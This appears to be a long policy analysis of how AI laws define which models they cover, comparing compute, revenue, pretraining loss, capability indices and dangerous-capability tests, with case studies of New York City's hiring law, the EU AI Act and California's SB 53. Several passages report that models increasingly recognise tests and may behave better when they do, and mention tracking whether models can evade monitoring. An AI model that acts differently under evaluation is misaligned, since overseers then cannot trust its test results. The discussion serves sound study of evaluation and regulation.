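Sacks's objection holds for the first test but not the second, at least for the startup as it is now. If a bill keeps the framework's financial condition, a small company can train a model above 10^25 operations without any duties. The condition also limits how unfairly fixed costs fall on small companies. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take 10% of the startup's $50 million revenue, but only 1% of a $500 million revenue.

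But Sacks wrote "eventually", and the third row shows how he could be right. The framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so more companies will exceed it if the industry keeps expanding. By then 10^25 operations may be an ordinary amount of computing. If so, the compute threshold will exclude hardly anyone, and the financial condition will largely determine who is covered. The definition would then have become the company test that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, without anyone voting to change it. A company with $500 million in AI revenue is no longer a small startup, but it might be far from the frontier.

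His claim about the size of the gap is less convincing because it depends on leading models taking about 10^27 operations to train. According to Kaplan, some Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26, less than ten times the proposed threshold. Setting the threshold near 10^27 would meet Sacks's demand, a law limited to true frontier companies, only if every such company trained its models in the most compute-intensive way.

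Advocates of stricter regulation criticized the draft as too weak, and they too said little about the compute threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for the outside evaluators who check models, or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A company could therefore clearly meet the scope definition and still face little risk that the government would block a model's release.

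The draft and the FRONTIER Act would also override parts of state laws on frontier AI, including California's, New York's and Illinois's. This makes the federal definition matter more, because a developer it leaves out might lose its state duties as well. For example, a company with $200 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has basic duties under SB 53 today. It would have none under the framework's definition, and if a federal law also displaced California's rules, it would not have to publish anything about the model. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's language on state laws.

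## What measurements of models say about compute thresholds

Sacks and Anthropic disagree about where to set a compute threshold, but no threshold will work for either of them unless the models trained with the most compute are generally also the most capable. In 2024 there was good evidence that they were. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures that make the connection look much weaker.

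### The case for compute in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in their GovAI paper that compute was the most suitable measure then available. They started from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm, because criminals can misuse them for more purposes and more people come to rely on them.

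Compute also has practical advantages. It is easy to estimate before training and hard to game, since using less compute usually produces a weaker model. Training costs more as compute rises, so a threshold spares small companies. The company that supplies the chips can also check how much compute a developer uses without learning the developer's methods. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take 40,000 chips about three months, and a cloud company would notice a customer using that many chips for that long.

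Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds to be only a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safety measures were needed. Capability tests could not be the first filter because they can't be run until there is a model to test.

Their recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute is less sound now than when they made it. Pre-training is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and they advised counting it alone because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If so, work that adds little to the count can change a model's abilities a great deal.

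### How many models will cross the line

In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) forecast how many models the thresholds would cover.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
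| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90% interval. Epoch AI's come from two scenarios, one in which investment in ever larger training runs levels off and one in which it booms. The middle forecasts are fairly close. If the number of models grows at a steady rate between Epoch AI's two dates, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range.

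Kumar and Manning first project the world's total computing for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 30% to 40% of it to training models that companies release, then divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of the computing used to train released models went to those trained with at least a tenth as much as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.

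For example, suppose that in one year developers use 3 × 10^27 operations to train released models, and the largest model takes a fifth of that, or 6 × 10^26. About 2.7 × 10^27 operations would then go to models trained with between 6 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^26 operations. If those models average 2 × 10^26 operations each, there would be 13 or 14 of them.

Epoch AI projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and separately projects how many notable models will come out each year. It then draws a size for each model from the historical pattern and counts the models above the compute threshold.

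Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which has gaps. It doesn't include models that companies keep for their own use. Of the 70 notable base models from 2023, only 44 have a figure for training compute. Coverage is thinner for smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations but classed only 156 as notable. Epoch AI also counts models that share a pre-training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it count as one, though a law might count them as two.

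The number of models above 10^25 FLOP differs from the number subject to duties in Europe. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules would not cover a model available only in China, and might not cover image generators. But companies that modify a covered model might acquire duties of their own.

Even so, the number of models above a fixed threshold will almost certainly grow quickly if training runs keep getting bigger. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that rises automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number.

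A rising threshold has two drawbacks. A developer would need to know the size of the largest training run, which is usually a rival's secret. The threshold would also depend on whichever company used the most compute, whether or not its models were the best. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would move to 5 × 10^26, and a more efficient company could build an equally capable model while staying well below it.

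### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Epoch AI estimates it by comparing models' scores on a capability index with the compute used to train them, and working out how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. Ho and colleagues, whose *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the basis for that index, put the gain at about sixfold a year. The time it takes for the compute requirement to fall tenfold is then:

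6^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years

A model that took 10^26 operations to train can therefore be matched with 10^25 about 15 months later. Suppose a developer had trained a model with 10^26 operations in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. By December 2026, matching it would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the required compute would take 25 months to fall tenfold, which is still short compared with how long statutes stay in force.

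The calculation assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many do not. In his made-up example, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. So the 15-month figure is more reliable for the step from 10^26 to 10^25 than for many such steps in a row. It is no reason to expect that hobbyists will soon train frontier models at home.

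A legislature could account for efficiency gains by cutting its threshold sixfold every year. But Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to grow 4.6-fold a year, so the largest run would grow nearly 28-fold a year relative to the threshold. The threshold would continue to correspond to a fixed level of ability, but the law would soon cover a huge number of models. If the legislature instead raised the threshold to keep the number small, increasingly capable models would fall outside the law. Heim and Koessler recognised good reasons to move the threshold in either direction.

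Other changes make compute a worse guide to ability even among models trained in the same month. Distillation does so because the larger model's training does not count toward the smaller one's total. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success, does count in California and Europe, but the count may greatly understate its effect on ability. Suppose pre-training takes 7 × 10^25 operations and later training adds a fifth, for a total of 8.4 × 10^25. If the later training improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training would have, the model is as capable as one would expect from 3.5 × 10^26 operations, but its total is still below California's threshold.

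A model can also use more computing when it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If they are right, two models trained with the same amount of computing could be about equally good at short answers but far apart on a hard problem that takes hours, and no schedule for lowering the threshold would correct for that difference.

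### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models, even some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added the same day that many took considerably fewer. He clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it put no limits on its own research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, artificial training text and reinforcement learning. But most of that compute would go into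 finding out how to train the model, so a threshold on the final run would not count it.

This is the best evidence so far that California's threshold is under-inclusive, because it comes from the company that knows its models' training compute and concerns models that were among the best in the world. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but that McCandlish acknowledges the company cannot see their figures. The evidence covers only one developer, and other companies' frontier models may all be above the threshold.

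The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's law and needs a safety plan, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the Claude models below the threshold. Outsiders can't tell which models those are, because Anthropic has not published each model's total.

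Nesov's estimates show why outsiders get these totals wrong. From prices and assumed profit margins, he had guessed that Claude Opus 4 and its successors started from a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, he guessed that Anthropic had used half as many chips, and 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic. Chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so the two changes together cut his estimate to a quarter, about 7.5 × 10^25. He could not observe the chip count or the precision from outside, and revising both moved his estimate from well above California's threshold to below it.

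If public estimates are typically too high, as Kaplan reports, the forecasts of model counts probably start with too many large models. They may also overstate growth, because they assume that developers will keep making training runs bigger. A regulator that planned its staffing around 30 models in 2027 might find fewer above the threshold, and some of the models it most wanted to examine might fall below it.

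Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute now holds only for some outsiders. A chip supplier can count operations if it knows which belong to which model, and a regulator with legal powers can demand a developer's records. Researchers, journalists and job applicants can do neither. Even invited evaluators face limits on what they can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers.

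*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how Anthropic divides its computing between different kinds of work, and says the company plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessors. That access would let the evaluators independently confirm a training total. McCandlish said that disclosing Anthropic's totals put the company at a competitive disadvantage, so other companies are unlikely to disclose theirs unless a law requires it.

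### Pretraining loss

Heim and Koessler describe a chain that runs from compute to loss, then to capability and finally to risk. Alternatives to compute thresholds measure something later in the chain, which is closer to what legislators care about, but developers generally have to wait longer for the results.

| Measure | What a developer needs | When it can know the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Plans or records of the training run | Before training, as an estimate |
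| Pretraining loss | Text the model has not seen | During or after pre-training |
| Capability index | A working model and many benchmarks | After training |
| Dangerous-capability test | A working model and specialists in each danger | After training |

Loss is an average over a piece of text. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the calculation uses the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

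loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower.

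In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that AI companies could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He argues that modern AI mostly harnesses an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large amount of data. Progress at prediction should therefore give warning of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but admits that he does not know what they will be.

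He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they are better able to understand and monitor AI. His proposal is meant to slow development, but a legislature could use the same number to decide whom a law covers. Loss is attractive for that purpose because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and because it reflects gains in efficiency. If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its model can fall below a compute threshold but stays on the same side of a loss threshold.

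Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The figures below come from 机器之心's reporting.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
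| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can't be compared, because each company used its own text, but the pattern within each company is the same. GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A law that covered OpenAI models with a loss below 0.89 would include GPT-4.5 but exclude o3, which is more capable.

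In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss sets a lower limit on its capabilities but no upper limit. A scope definition based on loss would therefore cover few weak models but could miss strong ones. A compute threshold could also miss strong models. It could have covered GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had made unusually large, and missed o3.

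The two measures also differ on when progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in those years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A regulator who tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress between the two models.

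Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test text was small, as Mowshowitz reports. Epoch AI's index shows no matching jump in 2026.

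Developers would have difficulty planning around a measure like loss, because its rate of improvement can change so much. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI's models would have needed almost three years to get from there to 0.70 at the old rate of improvement, but they need about five months at the new rate.

A shared loss threshold also requires shared units, and companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 900 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Only the second model falls below a threshold of 0.70, even though both predict the passage equally well.

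Defenders of the proposal answered that this was easy to adjust for, and dividing by characters instead of tokens would correct much of it. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which no rival can use. If a regulator published a standard text, it might end up in training data and make models look better than they are, but if the text were kept secret, developers could not work out in advance whether the law would apply to them.

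Developers could also distort their models' loss. A company could change how it ends pre-training, or train toward a slightly different goal, so that the model predicted text worse but did just as well after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the company would lose nothing. Kaplan regards this as a rational response to a limit, and not necessarily as deliberate cheating. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar objection in reply to Davidmanheim, who agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other measures were even easier to manipulate.

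Kaplan's last objection is that if a limit applied only to pre-training, companies could take a smaller model and rely more on reinforcement learning. He thinks this is riskier because reinforcement learning amplifies any flaw in how the training program rewards a model. As early evidence, he offers Anthropic's automated audits of four models from the same period. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, had a misalignment score of 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had 2.67, where lower is better. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored better partly because it behaves better when it recognises a test.

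Loss is more accurate than compute in one respect, because it reflects efficiency, but neither measures what happens after pre-training. Loss is clearly less workable, because developers learn it later than compute, outsiders cannot yet compare it between companies, and a company can make it worse without sacrificing anything.

### Capability indices

A capability index is meant to measure what the finished model can do. Individual benchmarks date quickly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%. By 2025, a law that covered models scoring above 85% would still have identified models at least about as good as GPT-4 on this test, but would no longer have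 separated the leading models from ordinary ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty. In a simplified form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A takes only that test and scores 73%, which implies an ability of 1. Model C scores 88% on it, which implies an ability of 2. C also scores 50% on a harder test, so that test has a difficulty of 2. Model B takes only the harder test and scores 73%, which implies an ability of 3. Because C took both tests, A and B can be compared even though they never took the same one. As old tests become too easy, researchers can add harder ones and keep the same scale.

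Equal differences on such a scale may not represent equal differences in real ability. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving, but less of one for a legislature, because a scope definition only needs to rank models roughly correctly and set a cutoff.

A legal threshold based on model scores would be hard to set, however. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a plausible range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law covered models scoring above 155, nobody could be confident whether it covered Gemini 3 Pro. Because the method estimates all the scores together, adding a new test or model can also shift the scores of existing models, so a developer's legal position could change even if its model had not.

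According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic also built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models only as the public could use them. The configuration matters because a model allowed to write at length before answering will usually score higher. A legal definition would have to specify the tests, the settings and how much output to allow.

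Kaplan prefers an index to loss partly because an index is harder to manipulate. A company that wants a lower score must either sell a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors are more likely to catch. He is right about the product customers use, as long as it is tested the way they use it. If the law let companies choose how much output a model could produce in the test, a company could lower its score at no commercial cost by setting a short limit.

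An index therefore measures capability more accurately than compute does, including the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning. It is less workable for the developer, which cannot know the model's score until it has paid to train the model. It may be more workable for everyone else, because anyone who can pay to use a released model can run public benchmarks on it, while the amount of compute used to train it usually remains secret. That advantage disappears for models that companies use only internally, because outsiders need the company's permission to test them.

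### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A general index can still fail to measure the dangers that a law on catastrophic risk is meant to address. A model might improve its score by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon. Tests of dangerous capabilities directly measure whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help a novice produce a pathogen. A definition based on them would be the most accurate if the tests were good enough.

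Tests for dangerous abilities have two weaknesses that more testing will not easily remove. First, they cover only dangers that someone has foreseen. Pachocki's main argument for a broad measure like loss is that the next important ability may be one that nobody is testing for. Second, models are getting better at recognising tests, and Pachocki expects this to continue as loss falls. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a low score does not prove that the danger is absent. A high score is much better evidence that the danger is present, since a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks.

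These tests are also the hardest to apply consistently. A team with more time, better tools or fuller access may find abilities that another team missed, so two competent testers could classify the same model differently. Someone must also decide how much help to a novice is too much. On present evidence, the tests are more accurate than compute thresholds but considerably less workable.

Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. If a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations and its methods are six times as efficient as those of a chosen base year, the effective total is 2.4 × 10^26. This is more accurate than a raw count, but the developer has to estimate the factor of six, which depends on the scale of the run and on which ability the developer chooses to compare. The error in that estimate is likely to be much larger than a 30% error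 in counting operations.

None of these measures is both more accurate and more workable than compute, so several proposals combine them. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to examine and capability tests to decide what to require. Faisal reports that Kaplan would track a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside evaluators inside the companies to check the figures. Under Heim and Koessler's arrangement, a developer still knows before training whether it will have to deal with the regulator, which is an advantage in a legal definition.

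A compute threshold works as a first filter only if it is low enough, because nobody will test a model it misses. A filter at 10^25 operations would catch many models that one at 10^26 would miss, including any of the 2026 Claude models that fall between the two. By Kumar and Manning's middle forecast, it would also cover 165 models by the end of 2028. Most of them would probably need little further attention. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, by about March 2028 even the lower filter could miss a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026.

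## What happened once the definitions applied

Researchers can test how well a threshold tracks capability by measuring models, but they can learn whether regulators and developers agree on what a law covers only once the law is in operation. The longest record comes from New York City, which has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023. Laws on frontier models are newer, and there is less evidence about them.

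### A law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to tell candidates about it at least ten business days before using it. They must also have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and post a summary of the results on their website. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

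The definition in New York City's AI hiring law has two parts. The first covers any computational process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That could include a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by their test results. The second is much narrower, because it requires the tool to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

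New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection held two rounds of public comment and postponed Local Law 144 twice before it settled how an employer must use an automated tool to be covered. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer is covered only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

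Two employers can therefore buy the same product and have different duties. The table shows four that use the same program to score applications.

| How the employer uses the score | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Rejects everyone who scores below 70 | Yes |
| Score counts for 40%, interview 30%, references 30% | Yes |
| Score counts for 30%, interview 40%, references 30% | No |
| A recruiter sees the score and uses her own judgement | Depends on how much it sways her |

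The second employer could leave the law's scope by moving ten percentage points of weight from the score to the interview. That might change very little for applicants, because a score that officially counts for 30% can still decide who gets the job if nearly everyone does equally well in the interview.

An applicant cannot see these weights. Employers have "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Companies often have to judge for themselves whether a law applies to them, as a developer does when it adds up its training compute. But a New York employer that decides it is not covered does not have to tell anyone, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision.

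### What 391 employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) investigated how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
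| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Wright and colleagues explain why these figures do not show that about 95% of employers were ignoring the law. An employer with no published audit report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have an audit that it preferred not to post. Outsiders cannot tell which of these employers are breaking the law.

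The difficulty is with the denominator:

compliance rate = employers that comply ÷ employers the law covers

If the law covered all 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, the 14 audit reports would mean 5% had met the audit requirement. If it covered 100 of them, the rate would be 14%, and if it covered only the 14 employers with reports, it would be 100%. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an observer can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

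They also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had decided against using them for jobs in New York City, so the law had at least changed that company's practice. Another employer had posted an audit report with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Several told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently thinking that this exempted them. But the rule also covers employers that give a tool's score the most weight.

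The study gives only a limited picture of the whole city. It covered employers that recruit Cornell graduates or offer popular internships, the law was only a few months old, and the students could not see notices that employers send after someone applies. A later study by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found many more public audits, 116 from the law's first 16 months, but there is still no count of the employers that should have published one.

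Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, because an audit can be used against them in a discrimination case. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

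Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results. If so, the information the public gets about hiring software under the law is too favourable as well as incomplete.

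The researchers suggest covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however it works and whatever the employer does with the result. This would be far more workable, since anyone who knew which product an employer used could tell whether the law applied. It would also be over-inclusive, because an employer that hardly looked at the score would still need an audit. And employers would lose the incentive that the present wording gives them to rely less on software.

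### What the city checked

The department mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department had not received a significant number, and that the agency "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants can't easily complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

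Complaints about hiring tools might not have reached the department anyway. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 on the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

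Two public bodies applied the same requirements to the same companies and reached very different results. But they disagreed about whether the audits were good enough, not about who needed one. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit, so the comparison tells us nothing about employers that had decided the requirements didn't apply to them.

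The Comptroller did find a weakness in how the department decided whether a tool met the definition. The department had arranged to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation but did not consistently use it, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the law lets employers exempt themselves without telling anyone, so there would be little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

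Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his priorities. To test the definition, his investigators would have to pick employers that have published nothing and find out how they use their scores. Even then, a recruiter may have no record of how much a score influenced her.

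Newer state laws on hiring software have not removed the problem. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notice where a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, which again depends on what happens inside the company. Illinois instead made it a civil rights violation, from January 2026, to use AI in employment decisions with a discriminatory effect. An employer there that wrongly thinks its software is not AI may have to defend that view against a rejected applicant, whereas New York City's law gives job seekers no right to sue.

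### Europe's general-purpose models

Training compute leaves less room for this kind of discretion, because it does not depend on how much attention a manager gave to a number. But the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply only if a model is general-purpose, and compute cannot fully determine that. The AI Act defines such models by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its preamble adds that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as significantly general, but the Act sets no training compute threshold for generality.

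The European Commission gave a compute threshold in its guidelines of July 18, 2025, two weeks before the rules began to apply. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. By the usual formula, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches this threshold after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, so the threshold covers models far smaller than the leading ones.

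The Commission had put out a working paper for comment that spring that proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Within three months, it raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^23. It could do so easily because the number is only what it calls an "indicative criterion". A model that only transcribes speech could exceed 10^23 operations and still not be general-purpose. Treating the number as indicative avoids some absurd results, but a developer near the threshold still has to interpret the wording of the definition.

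The guidelines also deal with companies that modify someone else's model. A modifier becomes a provider, with duties of its own, if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the test is:

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25

Fine-tuning that added 1% to the original total would use 3.6 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the test's threshold. Hardly any company that adapts a large model for its customers will become a provider under this test. That simplifies compliance for thousands of businesses, but a small amount of training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, and such training would fall below the threshold.

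A modifier often does not know how much compute the original model took. If it cannot find out or estimate the figure, under the guidelines it should use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. This fallback gives every modifier an answer, but the answer can depend on whether another company disclosed its compute. A company that spent 5 × 10^24 operations modifying the model in the example would count as a provider under the fallback, but not if the original developer had disclosed its total.

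Under the timetable in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), the Commission gained its full enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has therefore had only four months in which it could fine a developer for misjudging whether the rules cover it, and many older models do not have to comply yet.

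The best-known dispute over the rules so far was about how to comply with them, not which models they cover. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025)). The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, so a company that refuses to sign still has the same duties under the Act.

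A developer that believes its model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has no reason to notify the Commission. To an outsider, its silence is as ambiguous as a missing audit report in New York. But the Commission can check whether a model crossed the threshold more easily than the city can investigate an employer, because training runs leave records that the Commission has the power to request, while New York's investigators may have to work out what a recruiter was thinking.

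### California's first year

California's SB 53 also relies on developers to work out whether it applies to them. National Law Review advises companies to keep comparing their models and revenue with the statute's definitions, which it expects to expand. A large developer that accepts that the law covers it has to publish its safety plan, so others can at least see that it has accepted. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

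Such a plan shows that a company considers itself covered, but not which of its models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a company released a powerful model without a transparency report, the public could not tell whether it had broken the law or had trained the model efficiently enough to stay under the threshold.

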